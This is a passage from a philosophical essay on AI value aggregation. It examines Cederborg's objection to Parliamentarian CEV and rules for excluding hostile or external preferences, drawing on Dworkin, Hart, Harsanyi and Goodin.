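2. What it wants for him is therefore the most important thing about it, as far as he is concerned.
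3. If he has no meaningful say in what it wants for him, he has no reason to expect it to want to help him rather than hurt him.
4. He should therefore oppose building it.

Everyone can have such a say at the same time, so Steve isn't asking for special treatment. Cederborg admits that the argument won't persuade someone who wants all humans to suffer, or someone who wants any powerful AI as soon as possible. He also calls the feature necessary but not sufficient. The temple builders example shows that people can have a full say over the wishes about them and still be hurt by wishes about something else.

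The first premise is plausible and doesn't require Steve to be selfish. If he cares only about whales, an AI that wants to hurt him can do so by hurting whales. The premise fails only for someone whose concerns the AI can't affect, such as a person who cares only about whether a certain theorem is true. However, an AI that wanted to help Steve would be just as good at getting around obstacles, so the premise shows how much is at stake for him but not whether the AI will help or hurt him.

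The third premise has to do that, and it is too strong as it stands. A woman who gets on a bus has no say in what the other passengers want for her, but she has good reason to think they don't want her dead. Steve likewise knows that most people wish strangers mildly well or don't think about them. Suppose 99 people each wish him a benefit worth 1 and one person wishes him a harm worth 50. An AI that simply added up these wishes would favor helping him, by a margin of 49, even though he had no say in any of them.

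Kind wishes protect Steve only if the method of combining preferences lets them affect the outcome. In PCEV, a 1% minority can outweigh everyone else's goodwill. Other methods have other weaknesses, and Cederborg gives an example in which nobody feels strongly. It uses the Condorcet criterion from voting theory, which requires that an option win if it beats every other option in a one-on-one vote. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be sort of nice, other things being equal, if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. This option beats every other, so any AI that meets the criterion carries it out. The restriction rule would delete this wish before the vote, so the majority would have to vote on its other preferences.

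Cederborg's best reply to the woman on the bus is that nobody knows in advance whose wishes a given method will favour. During the seven years between Arbital's entry and Cederborg's objection, someone in Steve's position could have said that most people are kind and that nobody had found a flaw in PCEV. Cederborg concludes that Steve should reject designs without SPADI even if nobody can construct an example of them going wrong.

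This supports a weaker premise, which may be enough. Let *q* be the chance that a method has a hidden flaw and the AI ends up wanting hell for Steve, and suppose that otherwise he gets heaven. If hell is *h* times as bad as heaven is good, the project is worth (1 − *q*) − *qh* to him, the same formula as for the random draw. With *h* at 10,000, this is negative once *q* exceeds about one in ten thousand. A small doubt is therefore enough if hell is bad enough, even if Steve thinks the AI is much more likely to help him than to hurt him. Like the original bargain, the argument depends on how bad things can get for a person.

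A design with SPADI could also contain hidden flaws, so it is better for Steve than the project only if its flaws are less likely or less serious. Cederborg has reason to expect this, because it is hard to protect someone from a clever AI that already wants to hurt him. The safest time to step in is when the AI acquires its preferences about him. This is a good reason to want the feature, but it doesn't show that no design without it could be safe enough.

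### A say for each person or a list of bad wishes

The designers could also try to make Steve safe by removing hostile wishes. One commenter on Cederborg's 2025 post suggested a version of CEV whose delegates could want Dave to stop cracking his knuckles but could not want him to suffer.

Cederborg's reply describes a man named George who thinks it would be nice if all heretics received some specific treatment. Their suffering isn't his reason for wanting this, and his description of the treatment may not mention suffering. He might even want an AI to put them in whatever situation he himself would most regret. A filter for the wish to make people suffer would miss George, and his delegate would still have a large advantage in the negotiation because the heretics would give up a lot to escape the treatment.

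The restriction rule applies regardless of why George wants what he wants. His wish doesn't count because it is about the heretics, it isn't concern for their wellbeing, and they wouldn't approve of it. So the designers don't have to foresee every strange thing someone might want to do to other people, a task Cederborg considers hopeless with billions of people involved.

The rule may not give Steve everything that SPADI promises. He has a say over hostile and indifferent wishes about him, but under the wellbeing clause, well-meant wishes count whether or not he agrees with them, including his sister's wish that he stop smoking. If billions of people shared her concern, the AI might adopt a preference about Steve that he opposed and could not exclude.

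### Adding up wishes instead of negotiating

The rule can also be added to an AI that doesn't hold a negotiation. Such an AI might represent each person's wishes with a utility function, which gives every option a number, and choose the option with the highest total across everyone.

Each person's utility function has an arbitrary unit, so we can't tell from the functions alone whether the difference between coffee and tea matters twice as much to Alice as the difference between beer and vodka matters to someone else. The AI has to put everyone's utilities on a common scale before adding them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord discuss this problem in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

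Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour giving everyone's numbers the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's numbers from their mean. They claim this most plausibly gives everyone an "equal say". Cederborg tests the idea on a man called Bob, who wants one option and considers all the others equally worthless.

Suppose there are *N* options. Bob values his favourite at 1 and the rest at 0, so his mean is 1/*N* and his variance is (1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). To make the variance 1, the AI divides his values by its square root. The gap between his favourite and each other option becomes *N*/√(*N* − 1), which is about √*N* when *N* is large.

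An ordinary person likes many options. If she values half of them at 1 and half at 0, her variance is 1/4, and after rescaling the gap between a good option and a bad one is 2. Suppose everyone else puts Bob's favourite in the bad half, and they all agree on some other option that is good. Each of them counts for 2 against him, so he wins if √*N* is greater than twice their number:

| Number of options | Bob's gap after rescaling | Ordinary people he can outvote |
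|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | about 100 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | 500 |
| 2.6 × 10^20 | about 1.6 × 10^10 | 8 billion |

A superintelligence would have far more options than that. Cederborg gives the example of choosing a successor AI, where each possible design gives every person's delegate between 0 and 10^20 votes. There are about 10^40 ways to assign votes to just two delegates. The problem is much smaller for someone who uses the same method to weigh moral theories before choosing among ten actions. A theory that approved of only one of the ten actions would have a gap of about 3.3, enough to outvote one ordinary theory but not two.

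Bob's power comes from this way of rescaling. Another method, from *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, fixes each person's best and worst options at the same two values. Bob's gap would then be no larger than anyone else's, and two people could outvote him. It isn't obvious which method is right, though. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that a search for a principled method by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill, Ord and a collaborator failed "in a certain sense".

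Adding the restriction rule to the equal-variance sum helps if Bob's only wish is to see everyone else in agony. The AI deletes that wish, which leaves Bob valuing all options equally. His variance is then 0, so the AI can't rescale his utilities and has to leave him out of the sum.

For someone with other wishes, the result depends on whether the AI deletes before or after it rescales. Suppose a woman wants heretics punished and also wants a garden, with the punishment mattering three times as much to her. Each wish comes true in half of the options, independently of the other, so the variance of her utility is 9/4 + 1/4 = 2.5. If the AI rescales first and then deletes the punishment, having the garden rather than not having it adds about 0.63 to her rescaled utility. If it deletes first, the garden adds 2. She therefore loses most of her influence if the AI rescales first, but keeps all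 of it for the garden if the AI deletes first. Cederborg's rule doesn't determine which order is fairer.

Neither order stops Bob if his wish isn't about people. He might want all the matter in the solar system arranged into one exact sculpture, without caring whether anyone is alive to see it. Because this wish isn't about anyone, nobody can refuse to let it count, and Bob outvotes 8 billion people who would rather live. Preventing this would require a different scale or a cap on one person's weight in the total.

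## When a preference is about a person

Suppose everyone except Dave wants Dave to stop being the kind of person who likes to crack his knuckles. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg treats this as a clear case of a preference about someone. The case is much less clear if Dave's colleagues only want a quiet office, because then they don't care what kind of person he is, and a thicker wall would satisfy them as well as a change in his character. Dave should presumably get a say over the wish to change him, but it is harder to see why he should get one over the wish for quiet.

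The restriction rule needs a way to tell these wishes apart, because it applies only to preferences that are about somebody. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* doesn't supply one, and an AI sorting the wishes of billions of people would need something more exact than the ordinary meaning of "about". Here are three candidates:

- **Naming test:** a preference is about Steve if a statement of it names or describes him, alone or as a member of a class.
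- **Dependence test:** a preference is about Steve if facts about him matter to it for their own sake. In other words, two possible futures could differ only in some fact about Steve, and the person would still prefer one to the other.
- **Effect test:** a preference is about Steve if satisfying it would make his life go differently.

### Seven wishes under three tests

The table shows whom each wish is about, and so who gets a say over it.

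| Wish | Naming test | Dependence test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heretics should suffer | Every heretic | Everyone, since anyone could become a heretic | Heretics and the people who love them |
| No one should eat meat | Everyone | Everyone or nobody, depending on the motive | People who would otherwise eat meat or sell it |
| There should be no unbelievers anywhere | Every unbeliever | Everyone, since any believer could lapse | Unbelievers whom the AI would convert or kill |
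| I want to be richer than my neighbour | The neighbour | The neighbour | The neighbour, if she would end up poorer |
| I want to marry her | The woman | The woman | The woman and any rival suitor |
| This valley should stay empty | Nobody | Perhaps everyone | People who would otherwise live there |
| Wrongdoers should be punished | Every wrongdoer | Everyone, since anyone could do wrong | Wrongdoers, and victims who want justice |

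The naming test is easy to apply, but its results depend on the wording. A vegan could sincerely express her wish as "no one should eat meat", which covers everyone, or as "animals should live out their natural lives", which mentions no person. A man's wish for an empty valley passes as a wish about a valley even if his only reason is to keep refugees out. The test also catches harmless wishes, such as a fan's wish to buy Steve's childhood home. That wish describes Steve, but he may have sold the house decades ago and has no obvious claim to a say.

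The test has to cover classes as well as named individuals. One reader of Cederborg's first post suggested that people could have all knowledge of their existence deleted from other minds, so that nobody could refer to them. Cederborg replied that this wouldn't help the heretics. The fanatics want all heretics punished, whoever they are, and would still want this after forgetting every heretic they had met.

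The dependence test compares futures instead of sentences, so rewording a wish doesn't change the result. It also separates Todd from Jeff, the two animal rights activists whom nobody can tell apart in a debate. They could be offered two futures in which no animal suffers. In the first, people have come to believe that killing animals for food is wrong. In the second, people would happily kill animals for food, but the AI gives them meat grown without animals. Todd doesn't mind which future he gets. Jeff prefers the first because he wants people to have the right morality. Todd's wish is therefore about animals and Jeff's is about people, although both would say that no one should eat meat.

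This test has a problem when a fact is about both a person and something else. If Steve moves into an empty valley, it is no longer empty, so no two futures differ in only one of these respects. If his living there is a fact about him, then he and everyone else alive get a say over whether anyone may want an empty valley. If it is only a fact about the valley, then by the same reasoning a wish to drive Steve out of his home town is only about the town.

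The effect test counts some preferences as being about a person when the other two tests may not. The fanatic who wants to cover every planet with temples may not care what happens to the people in her way, and her wish needn't mention them. Under the effect test, her wish is still about everyone whose home she would build on.

The drawback is that people also affect each other by wanting the same things. A man could stop the AI from counting his rival's wish to marry the woman they both love. In the example of the ten neighbours and their plot of land, the gardener could exclude the players' wish for a pitch and the players could exclude her wish for a garden, which would leave their delegates with nothing to negotiate.

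A wish's effects also depend on how the AI satisfies it. It could make a man richer than his neighbour by giving him money or by taking hers. It could bring about a world without unbelievers by killing them, by converting them, or by letting them die of old age and creating only believers. The AI would need to know which method it would use before it could tell whom the wish was about. But in PCEV, the negotiation determines the method, and the negotiation can't start until the AI has decided which wishes count.

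### Wishes about several people at once

Cederborg applies his rule to each individual separately, but a wish can be about many people who disagree over whether it should count. Suppose the wish that no one eat meat is about everyone. Many vegans approve of counting it, but Steve does not. If the AI drops the whole wish, any one person can keep it from counting. If the AI drops only the part about Steve and does the same for everyone else who objects, the wish becomes one that willing people give up meat. Likewise, a wish to punish wrongdoers becomes a wish to punish only those who accept their punishment.

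Other wishes can't be divided in this way. An abolitionist wants a slave to be free out of concern for her wellbeing, so the wish passes the restriction rule for her. But the wish may also be about her owner, who would lose her. If a wish has to pass for every person it is about, and the owner still objects after extrapolation, the AI must ignore the abolitionist's wish.

The slave's own wish to be free could be excluded for the same reason. She can't be free while her owner keeps her, so her freedom is partly a fact about him, and it would affect him. A rule meant to protect individuals would then let him block her wish. The naming test avoids this, since she can want to be free without mentioning anyone else. The other two tests need an exception for what people want for themselves.

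### Dworkin's personal and external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin built such an exception into his account of which preferences a government should count, separating personal preferences from external ones in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). BLTC Research's *Preference*, a short introduction to the subject, describes a personal preference as one about what I do or get, and an external preference as one about what others do or get. The slave's wish to be free is personal, so her owner's objection doesn't matter.

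Dworkin was writing about utilitarianism, here the view that a government should satisfy people's preferences as fully as it can overall. He thought much of its appeal came from treating everyone as equals, since it gives a preference the same weight no matter who has it. External preferences undermine this equality. In one of his examples, many people in a community are racists who want scarce medicine to go to a white patient instead of a black patient who needs it more. If the government counts their preferences, the black patient may lose the medicine because other people think less of him.

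In another of Dworkin's examples, a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. To add numbers to the example, suppose 40 people want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 would use neither but prefer the pool because they admire athletes.

| | Pool | Theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preferences only | 40 | 45 |
| All preferences | 55 | 45 |

Dworkin called the larger total a form of double counting. Each swimmer benefits once from his own preference and again from the preference of someone who is pleased to see him get his way. The result is the same as if the 15 had stayed home and every swimmer had cast 1.375 votes.

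This argument applies to kind wishes as much as hostile ones, so it conflicts with Cederborg's wellbeing clause. If admirers give a swimmer extra weight, then a mother also gives her son extra weight when the AI counts her wish for his health. A man with many friends would have more people on his side in the negotiation than a man with none. Cederborg can accept this because his own argument for the rule is about Steve's safety and doesn't depend on everyone having the same number of supporters.

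Some of the seven wishes also fit oddly into Dworkin's categories. The wishes about heretics, unbelievers and wrongdoers are external. But "I want to marry her" is personal because it is about what the suitor gets, even though the woman has at least as much at stake. A sadist's wish to do the spanking himself is also personal, because it is about what he does. Exempting all personal preferences from the restriction rule would free the slave, but it would also let this sadist's preference back into the negotiation.

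### Hart's objection and Dworkin's reply

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the claim about double counting in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979, reprinted in Nino's *Rights*, 1992). In the town's vote, 100 people cast 100 votes. The swimmers and their admirers want the same thing, but each of them counts once. If the town ignored the 15 admirers, it would count them zero times and so fail to treat them as equals. Hart also thought that Dworkin had misidentified the wrong done to an unpopular minority when a majority bans its way of life. In Hart's view, the ban is wrong because it takes away liberty, and an argument about equality could not explain that.

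Hart is right about the arithmetic. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin defended his position with a different argument. He imagined people who want the preferences of a woman called Sarah to count for twice as much as anyone else's. If a utilitarian gives weight to this wish, Sarah gets more than her equal share because of a theory that contradicts utilitarianism. The same problem arises with a Nazi who wants the preferences of Jews to count for less. A utilitarian can be neutral between swimming and plays, but not about whether people's preferences count equally, because his method assumes they do.

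This is a better argument, but it covers fewer cases. The people who admire athletes don't think theatregoers matter less. And a fanatic could agree that a heretic's preferences have the same weight as his own and still want her to burn because he thinks she deserves it. It isn't obvious that he contradicts the utilitarian, at least not in the way the Nazi does.

Equal counting doesn't prevent the trouble in PCEV either. Each person has one delegate and one vote, as Hart would want, but the fanatics still get their deal because the heretics are so afraid of the imagined draw. So the case for removing the fanatics' wish doesn't depend on who wins the argument about double counting.

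### Preferences that mix the two kinds

Dworkin knew that many preferences are partly personal and partly external. His example is a white law student who wants white classmates. This preference is about the company he keeps, but such a student nearly always has it because of what he thinks of black people. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses personal preferences based on external ones as a separate problem in what he calls "laundering preferences", which means removing objectionable preferences before adding up the rest.

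Dworkin didn't expect a government to separate personal preferences from external ones. A ballot records what a voter wants but not why, and the voter may not know why herself. He proposed instead to give people rights against the decisions that external preferences are most likely to distort. An AI that could identify people's motives might separate the two kinds of preference directly, if there were a definite division between them.

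Sometimes they do. Suppose Steve loves whales, and three people would each prefer a world without them. The AI works out how much each person would value that world if Steve loved whales, and how much if he didn't care about them:

| | If Steve loves whales | If Steve doesn't care | Part that is about Steve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fisherman who wants the whales' food for his fish | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| An enemy of Steve's | 5 | 0 | 5 |
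| A fisherman who also dislikes Steve | 8 | 5 | 3 |

This applies the dependence test to Steve's feelings. The AI could delete the 3 that come from the second fisherman's spite and leave the 5 that come from fishing.

The answer depends on what the AI compares Steve's love of whales with. If Steve hated whales, the spiteful fisherman would be sorry to do him a favour and might value a world without them at only 2. By that comparison, spite accounts for 6 of the 8 he gives it now. It seems fairer here to compare with a Steve who is indifferent to whales, but the law student's case has no such neutral point. His contempt may have shaped his friendships, his sense of humour and where he feels at home. An AI could imagine many versions of him without that contempt, and those versions might want different classmates.

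### Hostility in disguise

An AI that knows what people want can't be fooled by how they describe it. If Fred hates Steve, he gains nothing by calling his hatred a principle, because the AI looks at how he ranks possible futures. The danger comes from people whose hostility really does take a general form. Some people hate particular heretics, while others want a just universe and sincerely believe that a just universe punishes heresy. A test that removed only personal hatred would leave all the bargaining power to the second group.

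The naming test is weakest in cases like that of a man who wants only an "ethical" AI, by which he means one that punishes heretics. It misses his preference, but the dependence test detects it because he prefers a future in which Steve suffers for his heresy to an otherwise identical one in which Steve doesn't.

Principles that affect some people far more than others are harder to judge. In *Taking Rights Seriously*, Dworkin distinguishes a right, which calls for giving particular individuals something, from a collective goal, which doesn't. But a goal still determines, given the facts, who gains and who loses. Economic efficiency, for example, may require a subsidy for an industry in some circumstances and a punitive tax on it in others.

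The preference "no one should cover their hair in public" doesn't single anyone out, but its whole burden falls on people whose religion requires them to cover their hair. One man might want this rule because he dislikes that religion, and another because he thinks citizens should be able to recognise each other. The AI could tell these motives apart by asking what each man would want if a different group covered its hair, since only the second would still want the rule.

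But this question wouldn't expose a consistent fanatic, who would want the same punishment for himself or his family if they became heretics. Steve is in no less danger just because the fanatic has no special grudge against him.

Someone can also hurt Steve through what he cares about. In Cederborg's lesser punishment, the AI tortures new minds because a heretic will care about them. The AI can test whether the fanatics' wish for this is about the heretic by changing her feelings about them, as it changed Steve's feelings about whales. If the fanatics would lose interest in the minds once she stopped caring about them, their wish was about her, and she gets a say over it.

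The fanatics might not lose interest, though. Cederborg stipulates that all the created minds are heretics too, so the fanatics may think these minds deserve to suffer on their own account. That part of the wish is about the new minds, so it would remain however the original heretic's feelings changed. Whether the new minds have a say in it depends on how the design treats minds that don't exist yet.

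The designers could also give the original heretic a say because she would suffer from knowing what happened to them. This would help her, but the designers would have to give everyone else the same protection for whatever they care about. A father who cared whom his daughter married could keep her wish to marry from counting, and a fanatic who couldn't bear the thought of heretics praying in peace could keep their wish to pray from counting. It seems better to give Steve a say over wishes that aim at him through the things he loves, but not over every wish that happens to affect those things.

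### The cost of a narrow test and of a wide one

The bargain in PCEV shows how costly a few missed wishes could be. Suppose again that 1% of people are fanatics who want hell for the rest, and that the test misses some of them because their wish takes an unusual form. If one of the other fanatics wins the imagined draw, she leaves ordinary people with nothing. The draw is then worth this much to an ordinary person, with heaven worth 1:

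| Share of fanatics whose wish the test misses | Hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good | Hell 10,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | −0.01 | −99.01 |
| One in ten | 0.89 | −9.01 |
| One in a hundred | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A test that catches nine fanatics in ten removes most of the threat if hell is only 100 times as bad as heaven is good. But if hell is 10,000 times as bad, even a test that catches 99 in 100 leaves ordinary delegates willing to settle for getting nothing. Designers who feared the higher ratio would therefore choose a wide test, even though it would also remove many wishes they wanted to keep.

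A wide test would remove most of what people want as citizens. A preference for almost any law is about the people who would have to obey it, and some of them will object. The wellbeing clause would keep some of these preferences, such as a wish for seat belt laws, but not preferences for laws that burden one person for the sake of another. Under the effect test, even Todd's wish would be about the farmers who would have to stop keeping animals. The animals have no delegates, and people like Todd could no longer bargain for them.

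The citizen who wants nobody to have much more than anybody else would also lose most of his wish. In *Rights, Goals and Fairness*, T. M. Scanlon points out that people often want equality for the sake of something else, such as relieving the suffering of those who have least or stopping the rich from having too much control over other people's lives. He thinks equality also matters in its own right, not just as a way to make particular people better off. Under a wide test, all of these wishes are about the rich, who could refuse to let them count. Only what the poor want for themselves would remain, and only if the design had an exception for personal wishes.

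The wish to punish wrongdoers would fare a little better, because people's wish to be safe would still count under the same exception and could justify locking up a dangerous man. But suppose a murderer is now harmless, and his victim's family wants him to suffer for what he did. Their wish wouldn't count, because it is about him, isn't concern for his wellbeing, and doesn't have his approval. The fanatics' wish about heretics wouldn't count for the same reasons. Most people would see a large difference between the two, because the murderer killed someone and the heretics only hold beliefs the fanatics think are wrong. To keep the family's wish and exclude the fanatics', the designers would have to decide who deserves to suffer, which is the kind of moral judgement that Yudkowsky did not want programmers to make in advance.

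## Counting only concern for the person's wellbeing

The wellbeing clause could be a rule by itself. Other people's wishes about Steve would then count only to the extent that they express concern for his wellbeing, and he would have no say over which ones count. His sister's wish that he stop smoking would still count, but his chess rival's wish to beat him would not, however much Steve enjoys the rivalry.

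Utilitarians considered rules like this before CEV, because they had to decide whether the satisfaction of hurting someone counts toward the total they want to maximise.

### Harsanyi, Goodin and the utilitarian sum

The philosopher R. M. Hare, whose defence of utilitarianism Chang describes, conceded that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to prevail if it were intense enough to outweigh their suffering. He didn't think this mattered much, because no actual Nazi had such an intense desire. The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988) that the weaker desires of enough Nazis could also outweigh the suffering. If a murder lowers the victim's utility by 1,000,000 and raises each Nazi's by 1, it increases total utility once there are more than a million Nazis for each victim. In a sum over all of humanity, billions of people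 could hate a single person.

In an earlier essay that Chang quotes, Harsanyi proposed leaving "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" out of the sum. He thought that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite. In his view, the spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality shouldn't count. The restriction rule treats a fanatic in PCEV similarly. The AI deletes his wish for hell, but his delegate goes on bargaining for temples.

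A fanatic could answer that he was asking for justice, not goodwill. Harsanyi's argument does not apply to him, but it does apply to people who would build CEV to help humanity. Arbital presents CEV partly as an answer to the question of how to help a large group of people.

In *Laundering preferences*, a chapter first published in 1986, Goodin (1995) defends such exclusions more generally. He compares the satisfaction of eating when starving with the satisfaction of indulging one's sadism. If only the amount of satisfaction counts, the two can't be distinguished, so many people turn to rights to protect the sadist's victims. Goodin thinks they give up on preferences too soon, because a preference is more than a position in a ranking, and someone who knows what lies behind it may be able to remove what is objectionable. According to Chang, Goodin also argues that deciding to aggregate preferences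 already implies limits on which ones can count.

That argument doesn't determine the limits, and Harsanyi himself drew them in two places. His first version kept affection for family and friends in the sum. By 1988 he had accepted Dworkin's view that all external preferences should go, including kind ones. The wellbeing clause falls between the two:

| Wish about Steve | Harsanyi's first version | Wellbeing clause | Harsanyi's later version |
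|---|---|---|---|
| His mother wants him to recover | Counts | Counts | Ignored |
| Tourists want him to keep wearing traditional dress because it looks charming | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| George, without malice, wants heretics like Steve to receive some strange treatment | Probably counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Fred hates him and wants him dead | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

Harsanyi's first version removes hostile wishes, so it depends on a complete list of hostile motives, and George's motive isn't on the list. The clause removes every wish about Steve that isn't benevolent, including George's.

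Harsanyi's later version makes more sense in a utilitarian sum than in a parliament. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for one another's welfare, because otherwise the same welfare counts more than once. Steve loses only this extra weight if his mother's wish is left out, since his own health is already in the sum. In PCEV, he would lose much more if everyone's kindness were left out, because nobody else who won the imagined draw would have any reason to spare him.

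### Kind motives and kind wishes

"Concern for the well being of Steve" could describe why someone wants something or what he wants. These usually go together, but not always:

- A rich man wants a sick girl to have an operation, because he would get a hospital ward named after him.
- A father wants his grown daughter never to leave the house, because he loves her and can't bear the thought of her getting hurt.

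If the clause is about motives, the father's wish counts and the rich man's doesn't. If it is about whether what they want is good for the person, the reverse is true on most views of what is good for a grown woman.

Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences is a list of motives. An AI applying a motive test would have to look for care rather than understanding, because a skilled torturer understands how his victim feels but has no sympathy for her. Adler, in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, defines sympathy as an attitude of care and concern and distinguishes it from empathy.

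The AI could test whether someone cares about a person by comparing futures. It would check whether the rich man would still want the girl to recover if the ward were going to have his name on it either way. If he wouldn't, his wish would be about his reputation. Extrapolation might not remove that wish, because a vain man may already know he is vain and not mind. The campaigner against green shoes, by contrast, gave up her cause when she discovered her own bitterness.

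For the person a wish is about, the motive behind it matters much less than the goal the AI ends up with. The girl gets her operation whether the rich man is vain or kind, and the daughter loses her freedom even though her father loves her. Excluding the rich man's wish for its motive would do little harm under Cederborg's full rule, because the girl would approve of the wish and so it would pass the approval clause. Admitting the father's wish could do his daughter great harm. These cases favour a test of content, perhaps with a test of motive added.

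However, an AI that tests the content of the father's preference has to know what is good for his daughter, while one that tests his motive can leave that judgment to him.

### Three theories of what is good for someone

Cederborg doesn't define wellbeing in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, and the definition can change which wishes pass. Arbital describes giving a vegetarian a pepperoni pizza as unhelpful, even if she would enjoy it more than any other kind. If wellbeing were simply pleasure, pepperoni would be the best choice for her.

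Philosophers have three main theories of wellbeing. On the first, a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. On the second, it goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, or what she would want if she were well informed. On the third, some things are good for her whether or not she wants them. Arbital quotes part of a list by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes life, activity, health, contentment and more than 25 other items.

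Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), defends the informed version of the second theory. He argues against the first theory that people want actual success and love, and would not settle for an illusion even if they could never detect it. His argument against the third is that friendship is good for human beings because they want company, and that a solitary creature without that desire would gain only practical help from it. He also sees no rational grounds for defining another person's interests by our values instead of hers.

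A believer wants a heretic to suffer because he thinks it will save her soul. If wellbeing is pleasure, a short punishment that spared her an eternity in hell would be good for her, but it would be bad for her if there were no hell. After extrapolation the believer would know which was true, so if he were wrong he would lose this reason to want her punished.

Another believer might think that a purified soul is good in itself, however it feels to have one, and new facts need not change his mind. If wellbeing is pleasure, his wish to purify the heretic through suffering doesn't count. On Harsanyi's theory, it counts only if she would want purification herself. On a theory of objective goods, it depends on whether purity is on the list of goods, so the people who write the list decide whether the AI may count a wish to make her suffer.

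A woman wants her brother, a drug addict, confined until he recovers. If wellbeing is pleasure, the AI would weigh his euphoria against withdrawal, illness and the rest of his life. It might favour confining him if he were young but not if he were dying.

On Harsanyi's theory, the brother's interests depend on what he himself would want after careful reflection. He may want to quit but lack the willpower, in which case the drug is against his interests even though he takes it every day. That alone doesn't justify confinement, because he may want to quit without wanting his sister to lock him up. If he would rather keep taking the drug after thinking it through, Harsanyi accepts his judgement. Harsanyi expects most dying patients to want painkillers, but he cites Griffin's report that Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he preferred torment to muddled thinking. On a theory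 where only pleasure matters, Freud's choice would probably be a mistake.

Under the theory of objective goods, it is unclear whether the brother should be confined. His health is a reason to confine him. Control over his own life is a reason both against and for confinement, because confinement takes that control away now and may give him more of it later.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it survives after the person repeatedly and vividly imagines the consequences of satisfying it. Harsanyi objects that a craving could survive any amount of this, even if the addict had concluded that he would be better off without it. An AI that worked out the brother's considered view by checking which of his urges persisted would therefore count the craving as part of that view.

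A man thinks the busy woman next door would be better off with a quieter life. If wellbeing is pleasure, he is right as long as she would enjoy that life more. Harsanyi discusses a similar case, in which a young man called Peter could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. An onlooker might correctly say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his chances of a job. But if Peter has no wish to choose the intrinsically more valuable subject, Harsanyi thinks it makes no sense to tell him he is wrong because that subject is mathematics. On this view, the neighbour's wish would count if the woman were mistaken about what would satisfy her, but not if he merely thought quiet lives were better. Frankena's list includes both activity and contentment but gives them no weights, so it doesn't settle how much of one she should give up for the other.

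Of these theories, Harsanyi's gives people the most protection from other people's ideals. But it has an odd consequence if it counts everything a person wants as part of their wellbeing. If a fanatic wants heretics to suffer, their suffering would be good for him. His brother, out of concern for the fanatic's wellbeing, would then want heretics to suffer too.

Some philosophers avoid this by counting only desires about conditions that significantly affect the person's own life. Harsanyi isn't sure that individual utility needs this restriction, because a sensible person would give her other desires very low priority. The fanatic doesn't, so an AI applying the clause would need the restriction. The AI could require the brother's wish to pass the rule for the heretics too, since the wish is about them as much as about the fanatic.

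### Kindness against a person's will

Under Cederborg's full rule, Steve can't exclude his sister's wish that he stop smoking. Her wish alone might not matter much, but suppose 8 billion people share it. Each of them cares about it only a billionth as much as about their own share of the future's resources, while Steve would give up his whole share to keep smoking. If the AI adds up everyone's wishes, theirs total 8 and his totals 1.

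Negotiation wouldn't help Steve much. To compensate everyone for letting him smoke, his delegate would have to offer 8 billion people a billionth of a share each. That comes to eight shares, and Steve has one. None of these people dislikes him, and they are all right that smoking harms his lungs.

A small group could do even more damage. Suppose that 1% of people believe everyone else needs an ordeal as bad as hell to purify the soul, and that they want this out of love. If the clause allows their wish to count, the draw is as bad for an ordinary person as it was when the 1% hated her. If the purifiers would settle for a milder ordeal, the same kind of deal is possible.

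This limits Cederborg's claim that almost any common-sense reading of the rule removes the threat. The claim holds for the fanatics in his thought experiment, who think heretics deserve to be in hell, because wanting people to get what they deserve isn't concern for their wellbeing. But the rule doesn't remove the threat from purifiers if "concern" refers only to their motive. How many purifiers would remain after extrapolation is unknown, and there may be very few.

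John Stuart Mill, whom Chang quotes, thought a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for forcing him to do anything. Harsanyi is a little less strict and would allow force to stop someone from doing himself "utterly intolerable damage" or seriously harming innocent bystanders. Otherwise he would allow only a refusal to help. For example, he thinks he has no right to use force to stop an alcoholic from drinking, but he can refuse to buy him another drink.

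Harsanyi's distinction works because an alcoholic whose friend refuses to buy him a drink can go and buy one himself. The distinction would mean much less to someone living under a Sovereign AI that controlled every brewery and shop, because he couldn't get a drink if the AI refused to help him.

In a milder example of unwelcome generosity from Arbital, someone tells an AI to give everyone a volcano lair because he thinks volcano lairs are neat. This isn't selfish, but it is inconsiderate to people who don't want one.

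### Three ways to give her a say

The designers could change the rule so that well-meaning people can't simply override the person they want to help. They could define her wellbeing by her own extrapolated view of what is good for her. They could replace "or" with "and", so that a wish has to satisfy both clauses. Or they could keep "or" but count concern for her only if she endorses it, for example by welcoming it from particular people.

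| Wish | "Or", as written | Her own view of her good | "And" | Concern she endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve's sister wants him to stop smoking, and he objects | Counts | Counts if he would agree, after extrapolation, that it is good for him | Ignored | Counts if he welcomes her concern in general |
| A chess rival wants to beat Steve, who enjoys the rivalry | Counts | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
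| A purifier wants a heretic to suffer for the good of her soul | Counts if "concern" means the motive | Ignored unless she would come to agree | Ignored unless she approves | Ignored unless she welcomes his concern |
| Strangers want a proud man to have enough to eat, and he refuses all charity | Counts | Counts if he would agree that food is good for him | Ignored | Ignored |

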